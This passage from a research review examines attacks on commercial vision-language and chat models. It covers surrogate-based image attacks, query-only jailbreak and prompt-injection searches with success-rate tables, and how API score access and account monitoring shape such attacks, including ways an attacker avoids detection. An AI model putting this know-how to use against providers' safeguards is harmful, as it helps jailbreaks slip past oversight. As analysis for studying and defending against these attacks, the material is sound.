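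Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, tested pairs of surrogates that differ in training or in *patch size*, the width in pixels of the square tiles an encoder cuts a picture into. Their attack, M-Attack-V2, is designed to make the target describe one photograph as if it showed the contents of another.

| Surrogate pair | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
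|---|---|---|---|
| Two CLIP models, patch size 14 | 94% | 6% | 92% |
| Two CLIP models, patch size 16 | 96% | 16% | 91% |
| Two CLIP models, patch size 32 | 79% | 70% | 59% |
| Two DINOv2 models, patch size 14 | 91% | 5% | 81% |

Attack images made on DINOv2, which learns from images without the captions CLIP uses, transferred to GPT-4o almost as well as those made on CLIP. GPT-4o was therefore vulnerable to images made on several kinds of encoder. On Claude 3.7, changing the patch size of the CLIP surrogates raised the success rate from 6% to 70%. Poor transfer to Claude may have depended more on details such as patch size than on whether Claude's encoder broadly resembled CLIP.

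*On Success and Simplicity* (2026) also attacks without CLIP, using ALBEF, an older open vision-language model, as the surrogate. Its attack succeeded in 72% of cases on GPT-4.1 mini and 50% on GPT-5 mini. These rates aren't comparable with the others because the attack alters the caption as well as the image, and the target is asked whether the two match.

### Transfer to models of 2026

On newer models, the pattern has reversed. With four CLIP surrogates, M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 97% of 100 image pairs against Claude Sonnet 5.5, but on only 60% against GPT-6 Astra and 61% against GPT-6.1 Sol. The older M-Attack, whose method Zhang and colleagues followed for their transfers, reached 85% against the Claude model and 40% against each GPT model. If a high transfer rate revealed a CLIP-like encoder, these results would now suggest that Anthropic's model has one.

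A more varied set of surrogates helped on the GPT models. When Zhao and colleagues added DINOv2 and the open vision-language model InternVL3-1B, M-Attack-V2's success rate rose to 73% on GPT-6 Astra and 75% on GPT-6.1 Sol. These attacks could change each colour value by at most 16 brightness levels, half the limit in the 2025 test. With a limit of 4, no attack they tested succeeded on more than 20% of image pairs on the GPT-6 models.

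Claude was also easier to fool than GPT in a larger test. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) used five surrogates and 1,000 image pairs. In August 2026, its attack succeeded on 76% of pairs against Claude Opus 5, 81% against Gemini 3.7 Flash and 56% to 61% against three versions of GPT-5.6.

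Success rates from different papers can conflict even for the same attack and target. Jia and colleagues report 42.5% for M-Attack on Claude Sonnet 4.6, while *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* reports 9%. The two tests used different surrogates and images. The scoring can't explain the gap, because the lower figure comes from the more lenient judge.

The scoring does have a large effect elsewhere. A judge compares the target's description of the altered image with its description of the image the attack imitates, and scores their similarity from 0 to 1. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* sets the threshold for success at 0.3. At that threshold, its attack with target queries succeeded 97% of the time on GPT-5 and 70% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The rates fall to 69% and 31% at 0.5, the threshold Jia and colleagues use, and to 28% and 7% at 0.8. Human annotators agreed with the 0.3 threshold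 in 94% of 300 cases, so it isn't obviously too low.

*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* is also the closest recent test of what queries add to a surrogate attack. Using the target's answers instead of an open model's took 121 queries per image and raised success only slightly. With 100 image pairs per target, chance could explain the difference on each of the three models. Without answers from either model, success fell from 70% to 19% on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the attack still reached 91% on GPT-5. The Claude figure needs some caution because other transfer attacks in the paper also did unusually badly on that model.

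An older hybrid, AttackVLM, did no better with queries to the target than without them, succeeding on 0% to 3% of pairs with queries and 0% to 4% without. It used a single CLIP surrogate in this test, and its starting images were evidently too weak for queries to help.

Transfer attacks are also starting to take less computation to prepare. In *Beyond Random Starts*, Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to produce altered images directly, without a new search on the surrogates for each image. On open models, these images fooled the target 54.9% of the time, with about a hundredth of the computation of a standard attack. Using them as starting points for a further search on the surrogates improved the strongest existing attack by 4.4 points on average across GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. The method doesn't query the target while preparing an image.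 A hybrid attacker could use its images as a starting point, but Shahgir and colleagues did not test this.

These 2026 comparisons show that open surrogates are enough to make many current closed models misread images. None of them includes a query-only attack, so they don't show how much of that success an attacker could achieve with queries alone.

### Text attacks with queries alone

Zhang and colleagues also used comparisons for jailbreaks, without a surrogate. Their search changes tokens at the end of a prompt and asks the target to compare the old and new versions. They tested 50 harmful requests with up to 200 queries each, and language models judged the replies. The table gives the results for closed models.

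| Target | Before the search | With score access | With comparisons | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 54% | 100% | 100% | 6.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 28% | 56% | 98% | 4.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0% | not available | 100% | 12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | not available | 40% | 79.3 |

The attack also succeeded on every request to two open Llama 3.1 models. A surrogate could not have raised the success rate where queries alone reached 100%, and it could have saved only a few queries. On Claude Sonnet 4, 30 of the 50 requests failed, so a surrogate might have helped, but the text tests did not include a hybrid attack.

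Zhang and colleagues started their search from text that earlier researchers had tailored to each model. On GPT-4 Turbo, that text worked on more than half the requests before any search. With a random start, success on Claude Sonnet 3.5 fell from 100% to 78%, and the average number of queries rose from 12.5 to 27.9. On Llama-3.1-70B, the random start made almost no difference. The earlier researchers also used transfers between models, so some of the tailored text may derive partly from surrogates.

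The comparison-based search beat the score-based search by 42 points on GPT-4.1 mini. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the score-based search triggered the model's defences by pushing directly for a compliant opening, while a request to compare two prompts looked harmless. GPT-4o mini, which isn't among the jailbreak results, consistently refused to make the comparisons, so the search couldn't work on it.

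Attacks using queries alone left more room for improvement in prompt injection. In a test of 56 cases, an attack succeeded if the model carried out the hidden instruction, for example by sending an email.

| Target | Before the search | With comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 32.1% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 23.2% | 75.0% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 28.6% | 55.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 26.8% | 62.5% |

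On the two GPT models, comparisons worked about as well as scores. Between 12% and 45% of cases still failed, but Zhang and colleagues did not test whether a surrogate would have solved any of them.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that query-only jailbreaks nearly always succeed on older models but not on all newer ones. *REPRO* (2026) reports success on all 50 requests for every model it tested, including GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini, without a surrogate or score access. *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026) reports that earlier attacks, including PAIR and TAP, failed on every request to GPT-5, while its own attack succeeded on 18.7%. That paper presents its results on closed models as transfers, so PAIR and TAP may not have been able to adapt to GPT-5's answers. If they couldn't, their failure is weak evidence about what queries alone can do. A surrogate could help most on models like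 GPT-5, where existing attacks usually fail.

### Does a misread image predict harmful help?

An attack that makes a model call a dog a fish changes what the model recognizes in an image, whereas a jailbreak has to stop the model from refusing a harmful request. Experiments on open models suggest that images transfer much less well for jailbreaks.

*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) optimised images to make models comply with harmful requests. Images optimised on one model did not work on any other, even one with the same image encoder. Images optimised on eight models at once worked on all eight, including for requests not used in the optimisation, but on no model outside the group. A shared encoder may help explain why misreadings transfer, but it was not enough to make these jailbreaks transfer.

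*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) suggests that text jailbreaks transfer more readily than image jailbreaks because text enters every language model as the same words. An image reaches the language model only after an encoder and a connecting layer have turned it into internal numbers, and models represent information differently at that stage. As evidence, the paper found text jailbreaks that transferred between vision-language models of a family whose image jailbreaks had not. Misreadings may transfer better because different encoders have learned to recognise many of the same objects. If an image is altered so that several encoders register it as a fish, the next encoder is likely to do so too, but encoders need not have in common whatever features would make a language model stop refusing.

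The surrogate benefit of about 40 points on most of the closed models therefore can't be used to estimate the benefit in a jailbreak. A hybrid attack that aims at harmful answers would be a better guide, and *Mosaic* (2026) describes one for closed vision-language models. The attack optimises an image on several open models, submits it with a reworded request, and revises both if the target's answer isn't harmful enough. Measuring the surrogates' contribution would require running the same attack with the reworded requests but without the optimised images.

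## Deployed services: narrower interfaces and what real attackers do

PAL and GCQ both used probabilities that OpenAI's API returned in early 2024. OpenAI had already restricted access to these probabilities once and soon did so again. Both restrictions made existing attacks more expensive, so they are rough natural experiments on how much attackers depend on the target's feedback.

### What OpenAI's two changes did to published attacks

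Until about September 2023, a developer could submit a text and get back the probability of each token in it, so one query was enough to find how likely the target was to write a given string after a given prompt. OpenAI then stopped returning probabilities for tokens in the prompt. Hayase and colleagues could still work out this probability from what remained, but by their formula, a 20-token string after a 20-token prompt took about 610 tokens instead of roughly 40. GCQ's low costs already included the price of these extra tokens.

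In March 2024, OpenAI made a change that blocked GCQ's scoring technique. Hayase and colleagues called the technique obsolete for OpenAI's models and wrote that any attack still possible in May 2024 would be "significantly more expensive". Sitawarin and colleagues added a note to PAL's published code saying that the change might affect the attack's success. Neither team reports results with the change in place.

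A different kind of attack gives an idea of the size of the increase. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) extracted the final layer of two small OpenAI models for under $20 by collecting a very large number of token scores. Their most efficient method with access to probabilities needed 0.25 queries per score, while the best method without them needed 3.7, about 15 times as many, and produced less precise scores. A jailbreak search collects far fewer scores for each prompt, so the number of queries it needs may have risen by a different factor.

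OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces in response to this work. The timing suggests that OpenAI's March change was part of that response. If so, OpenAI made it to protect the weights, and any effect on jailbreaks was incidental.

More expensive queries should favour hybrid attacks, because the work on the surrogate costs the same as before. If queries to the target had been ten times as expensive, PAL would have cost about half as much per success as its version without a surrogate. The figures of Carlini and colleagues make an increase of that size plausible. The calculation assumes that each attack would still need as many scored prompts as before, and nobody has tested this by running the attacks before and after either change.

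### Which services return scores in late 2026

Google added token probabilities to Gemini's output and appears to have since removed them from newer models. In July 2025, Google engineer Eric Dong announced in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* that Gemini models on the company's cloud platform would return probabilities for the chosen token and its main alternatives. By April 2026, users in the forum thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* were reporting that the feature had stopped working on the newer models. Another user, J_Kvt, later asked whether this was a fault in the thread *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*. A reply said that the models were working as intended and that Gemini 3.X no longer returns probabilities. Neither thread gives a reason, and a forum reply is weaker evidence than official documentation.

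OpenAI's policy on requests for probabilities depends on the model. Its developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, tells developers to remove these requests unless they turn off the model's reasoning, which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't allow. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes an interface for using Claude through OpenAI's software. The interface ignores requests for probabilities and always leaves the field for them empty in the response.

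| Provider and models | Does the interface return scores? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | Official guide, November 2026 |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning off | Official guide, November 2026 |
| Anthropic: Claude models, through the OpenAI-compatible interface | No | Official documentation, November 2026 |
| Google: Gemini 3.X | No | Forum reply, by August 2026 |
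| Google: Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | User report, by August 2026 |

Where OpenAI does return scores, it returns more at each position than it did in 2024. *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its interfaces, gives a limit of 20 alternatives per position, compared with the five available to PAL. The scores cover only tokens that the model writes, so the access lost in 2023 has not returned. They also come from the model with its reasoning off, and it may refuse different requests when it reasons first.

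PAL and GCQ therefore can't run as published on GPT-6 Astra, or on Claude through this interface. For such models, the practical question is how much a surrogate helps a search that can use only the model's text output.

### Two predictions about text-only services

A surrogate should be more valuable when each query returns less feedback. The theory of label-only image attacks predicts this, and image tests on GPT-4o mini support it, with the surrogate helping far more when the attacker could not see scores. If jailbreaks follow the same pattern, attackers will have more reason to use open weights when a provider stops returning scores.

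The comparison search of Zhang and colleagues supports the opposite prediction, because it jailbroke several models in a handful of queries without reading any scores. If attackers can make up for the missing scores with so few queries, a surrogate can add little.

However, surrogates can still help when the text signal is usable. The image attacks on GPT-4o mini also used the comparison search, and the surrogate helped them a great deal.

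An experimenter could test the two predictions by running four versions of one jailbreak attack on the same target: with scores and with text only, each with and without a surrogate. The first prediction is right if the surrogate helps clearly more with text only than with scores. The second is right if the surrogate helps little with text only, and no more than it does with scores. The experimenter would have to tune the search separately for each interface, because a poorly tuned text-only search would exaggerate the surrogate's benefit.

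The target also has to resist query-only attacks often enough to leave room for improvement. Claude Sonnet 4 would meet this requirement, since the comparison search failed on most requests, but its interface offered no scores. An open-weight model behind an artificially restricted interface would work, as Llama-2-7B did for PAL.

Such a test needs more requests than most jailbreak experiments use. If each of the four versions succeeds on about half of 50 requests, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the two benefits is about 28 percentage points. With 200 requests, it falls to about 14, and it should shrink further if all the versions use the same requests.

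### How long a search can run before a provider stops it

A provider that watches for long runs of similar requests may close the attacker's account before the search finishes.

A model with invented numbers illustrates how this affects the surrogate's value. Suppose each query carries a 0.1% chance that the provider notices the attack and closes the account. The chance of making n queries without detection is then 0.999ⁿ. In each row of the table, the surrogate reduces the number of queries needed by three quarters.

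| Queries without surrogate | Queries with surrogate | Chance of finishing without surrogate | Chance of finishing with surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 98% | 99.5% |
| 2,000 | 500 | 14% | 61% |
| 40,000 | 10,000 | practically zero | less than 0.01% |

The saving matters most for the search of 2,000 queries, because the shortest search was already fairly safe and the longest is still hopeless with a single account. In practice, the risk per query probably grows during a search, since a thousand requests that differ by one token are more conspicuous than ten. If so, a surrogate that shortens the search would remove the later, riskier queries.

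Such monitoring is hard to do well. Carlini and colleagues note that researchers have proposed detectors for the query patterns of model theft and adversarial examples, but these detectors are often vulnerable to attack themselves. A provider could instead limit how many queries of a certain kind anyone may make about one prompt. It would then have to record every user's queries and pool the records across accounts, because one attacker can open several. Carlini and colleagues warn that this pooling can create significant privacy risks.

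OpenAI's current interfaces include a more limited measure. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* asks developers whose applications serve many people to send a stable identifier for each user. OpenAI uses these identifiers to help find users who may be breaking its rules. The identifiers can link requests from the same person, but the documentation doesn't show how well this catches an automated search.

Early blocking is a more serious obstacle for a hybrid attack. With GPT-5.6, classifiers check for cyber and biology misuse as the model writes, and can block the answer or pause it for several seconds. If the provider also closed the account after the first few blocked attempts, the attacker would lose access before reaching the point where a surrogate could save thousands of queries.

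The surrogate could still improve the first attempt, but the attack would then be no more than an ordinary transfer attack. In tests by Sabbaghi and colleagues, the first prompt selected using a single surrogate worked on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet far less often than trying the whole collection of prompts. An attacker who lost the account after one failure would have the lower success rate.

A separate filter also makes the attack harder, because a surrogate chosen to resemble the target may not predict well what the filter will block. Hayase and colleagues expect that a filter for improbable text would detect GCQ's prompts, which contain many seemingly random tokens. The filter would reject even the prompts that the surrogate ranked highly, unless the attacker changed the method to produce more natural text.

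Providers can't block as strictly as they like, because safeguards can interrupt legitimate work. OpenAI acknowledges that its own may do so, particularly where attack and defence look alike at first. Any effective limit on repeated attempts also favours attackers who do most of their work offline. The guided diffusion attack, for example, submitted only five finished prompts per request. Close monitoring could therefore push attackers from hybrid attacks towards pure transfer, which relies even more on open weights.

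### Do real attackers optimise at all?

The best-known study of what real attackers do is *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023), a position paper by researchers and practitioners. It presents three case studies with contributions from large companies and reviews recent papers from leading conferences. Its material includes 100 "evasive" phishing pages and an analysis of submissions to a 2021 contest in evading phishing detectors. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), Apruzzese and colleagues could not identify an attacker who computes gradients to craft real attacks.

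Later papers repeat this finding without necessarily adding evidence for it. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), for example, cites the 2023 paper for the lack of concrete evidence that anyone has used gradients to evade an intrusion detector. It argues that simple changes, made without any knowledge of the model, are a more practical threat.

The finding is also narrower than it may seem, because an attacker can use a surrogate without computing gradients, for instance by filtering candidates using only the surrogate's scores. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who makes random changes to a file and keeps the best candidate. If this attacker used a downloaded model to choose the best candidate before trying it on the real detector, the attack would optimise on a surrogate and still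 fit the slogan that real attackers don't compute gradients.

*A No-Defense Defense* points out that operators of intrusion detectors don't design them for outsiders to query, which rules out most hybrid attacks. Anyone can query a chatbot, but many attackers may never need a surrogate to jailbreak one, because they can rephrase the request themselves or have another model do it.

The evidence is also dated, because Apruzzese and colleagues presented their paper in February 2023, months before Zou and colleagues published the token search that PAL and GCQ adapt. Running such a search took specialist skill at the time. *Claudini* found that AI agents can now write and tune attack algorithms, so the need for skill may deter fewer people than it did then.

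Lists of real attacks, on the other hand, can overstate the threat. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real cases, mostly from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. In some, academics attacked a working product without malice, and it isn't clear who else would want to. Carlini and colleagues' theft of layers from OpenAI's models was similar research, done with the company's permission. It proves that the attack works on a commercial service but isn't evidence that criminals use it.

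The misuse reports that AI providers publish can easily miss criminal use of surrogates, because the attacker runs the surrogate on private hardware and the provider sees only the prompts that arrive. A polished first prompt could come from a surrogate, a public collection of jailbreaks or a search on another account. Attacks that succeed unnoticed go unreported, and a provider may prefer not to publish the details of those it does notice.

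How much the absence of reports should count depends on how likely a report would be if attackers were using surrogates. Suppose someone starts with a 50% estimate that they are. If such use had a 5% chance of being reported, finding no reports should lower the estimate to about 49%. If the chance were 80%, the estimate should fall to about 17%. The lower chance seems closer to the truth, because the method leaves so little trace with the provider. Seized computers or leaked attack tools would be much better evidence, because they could contain the surrogate itself.
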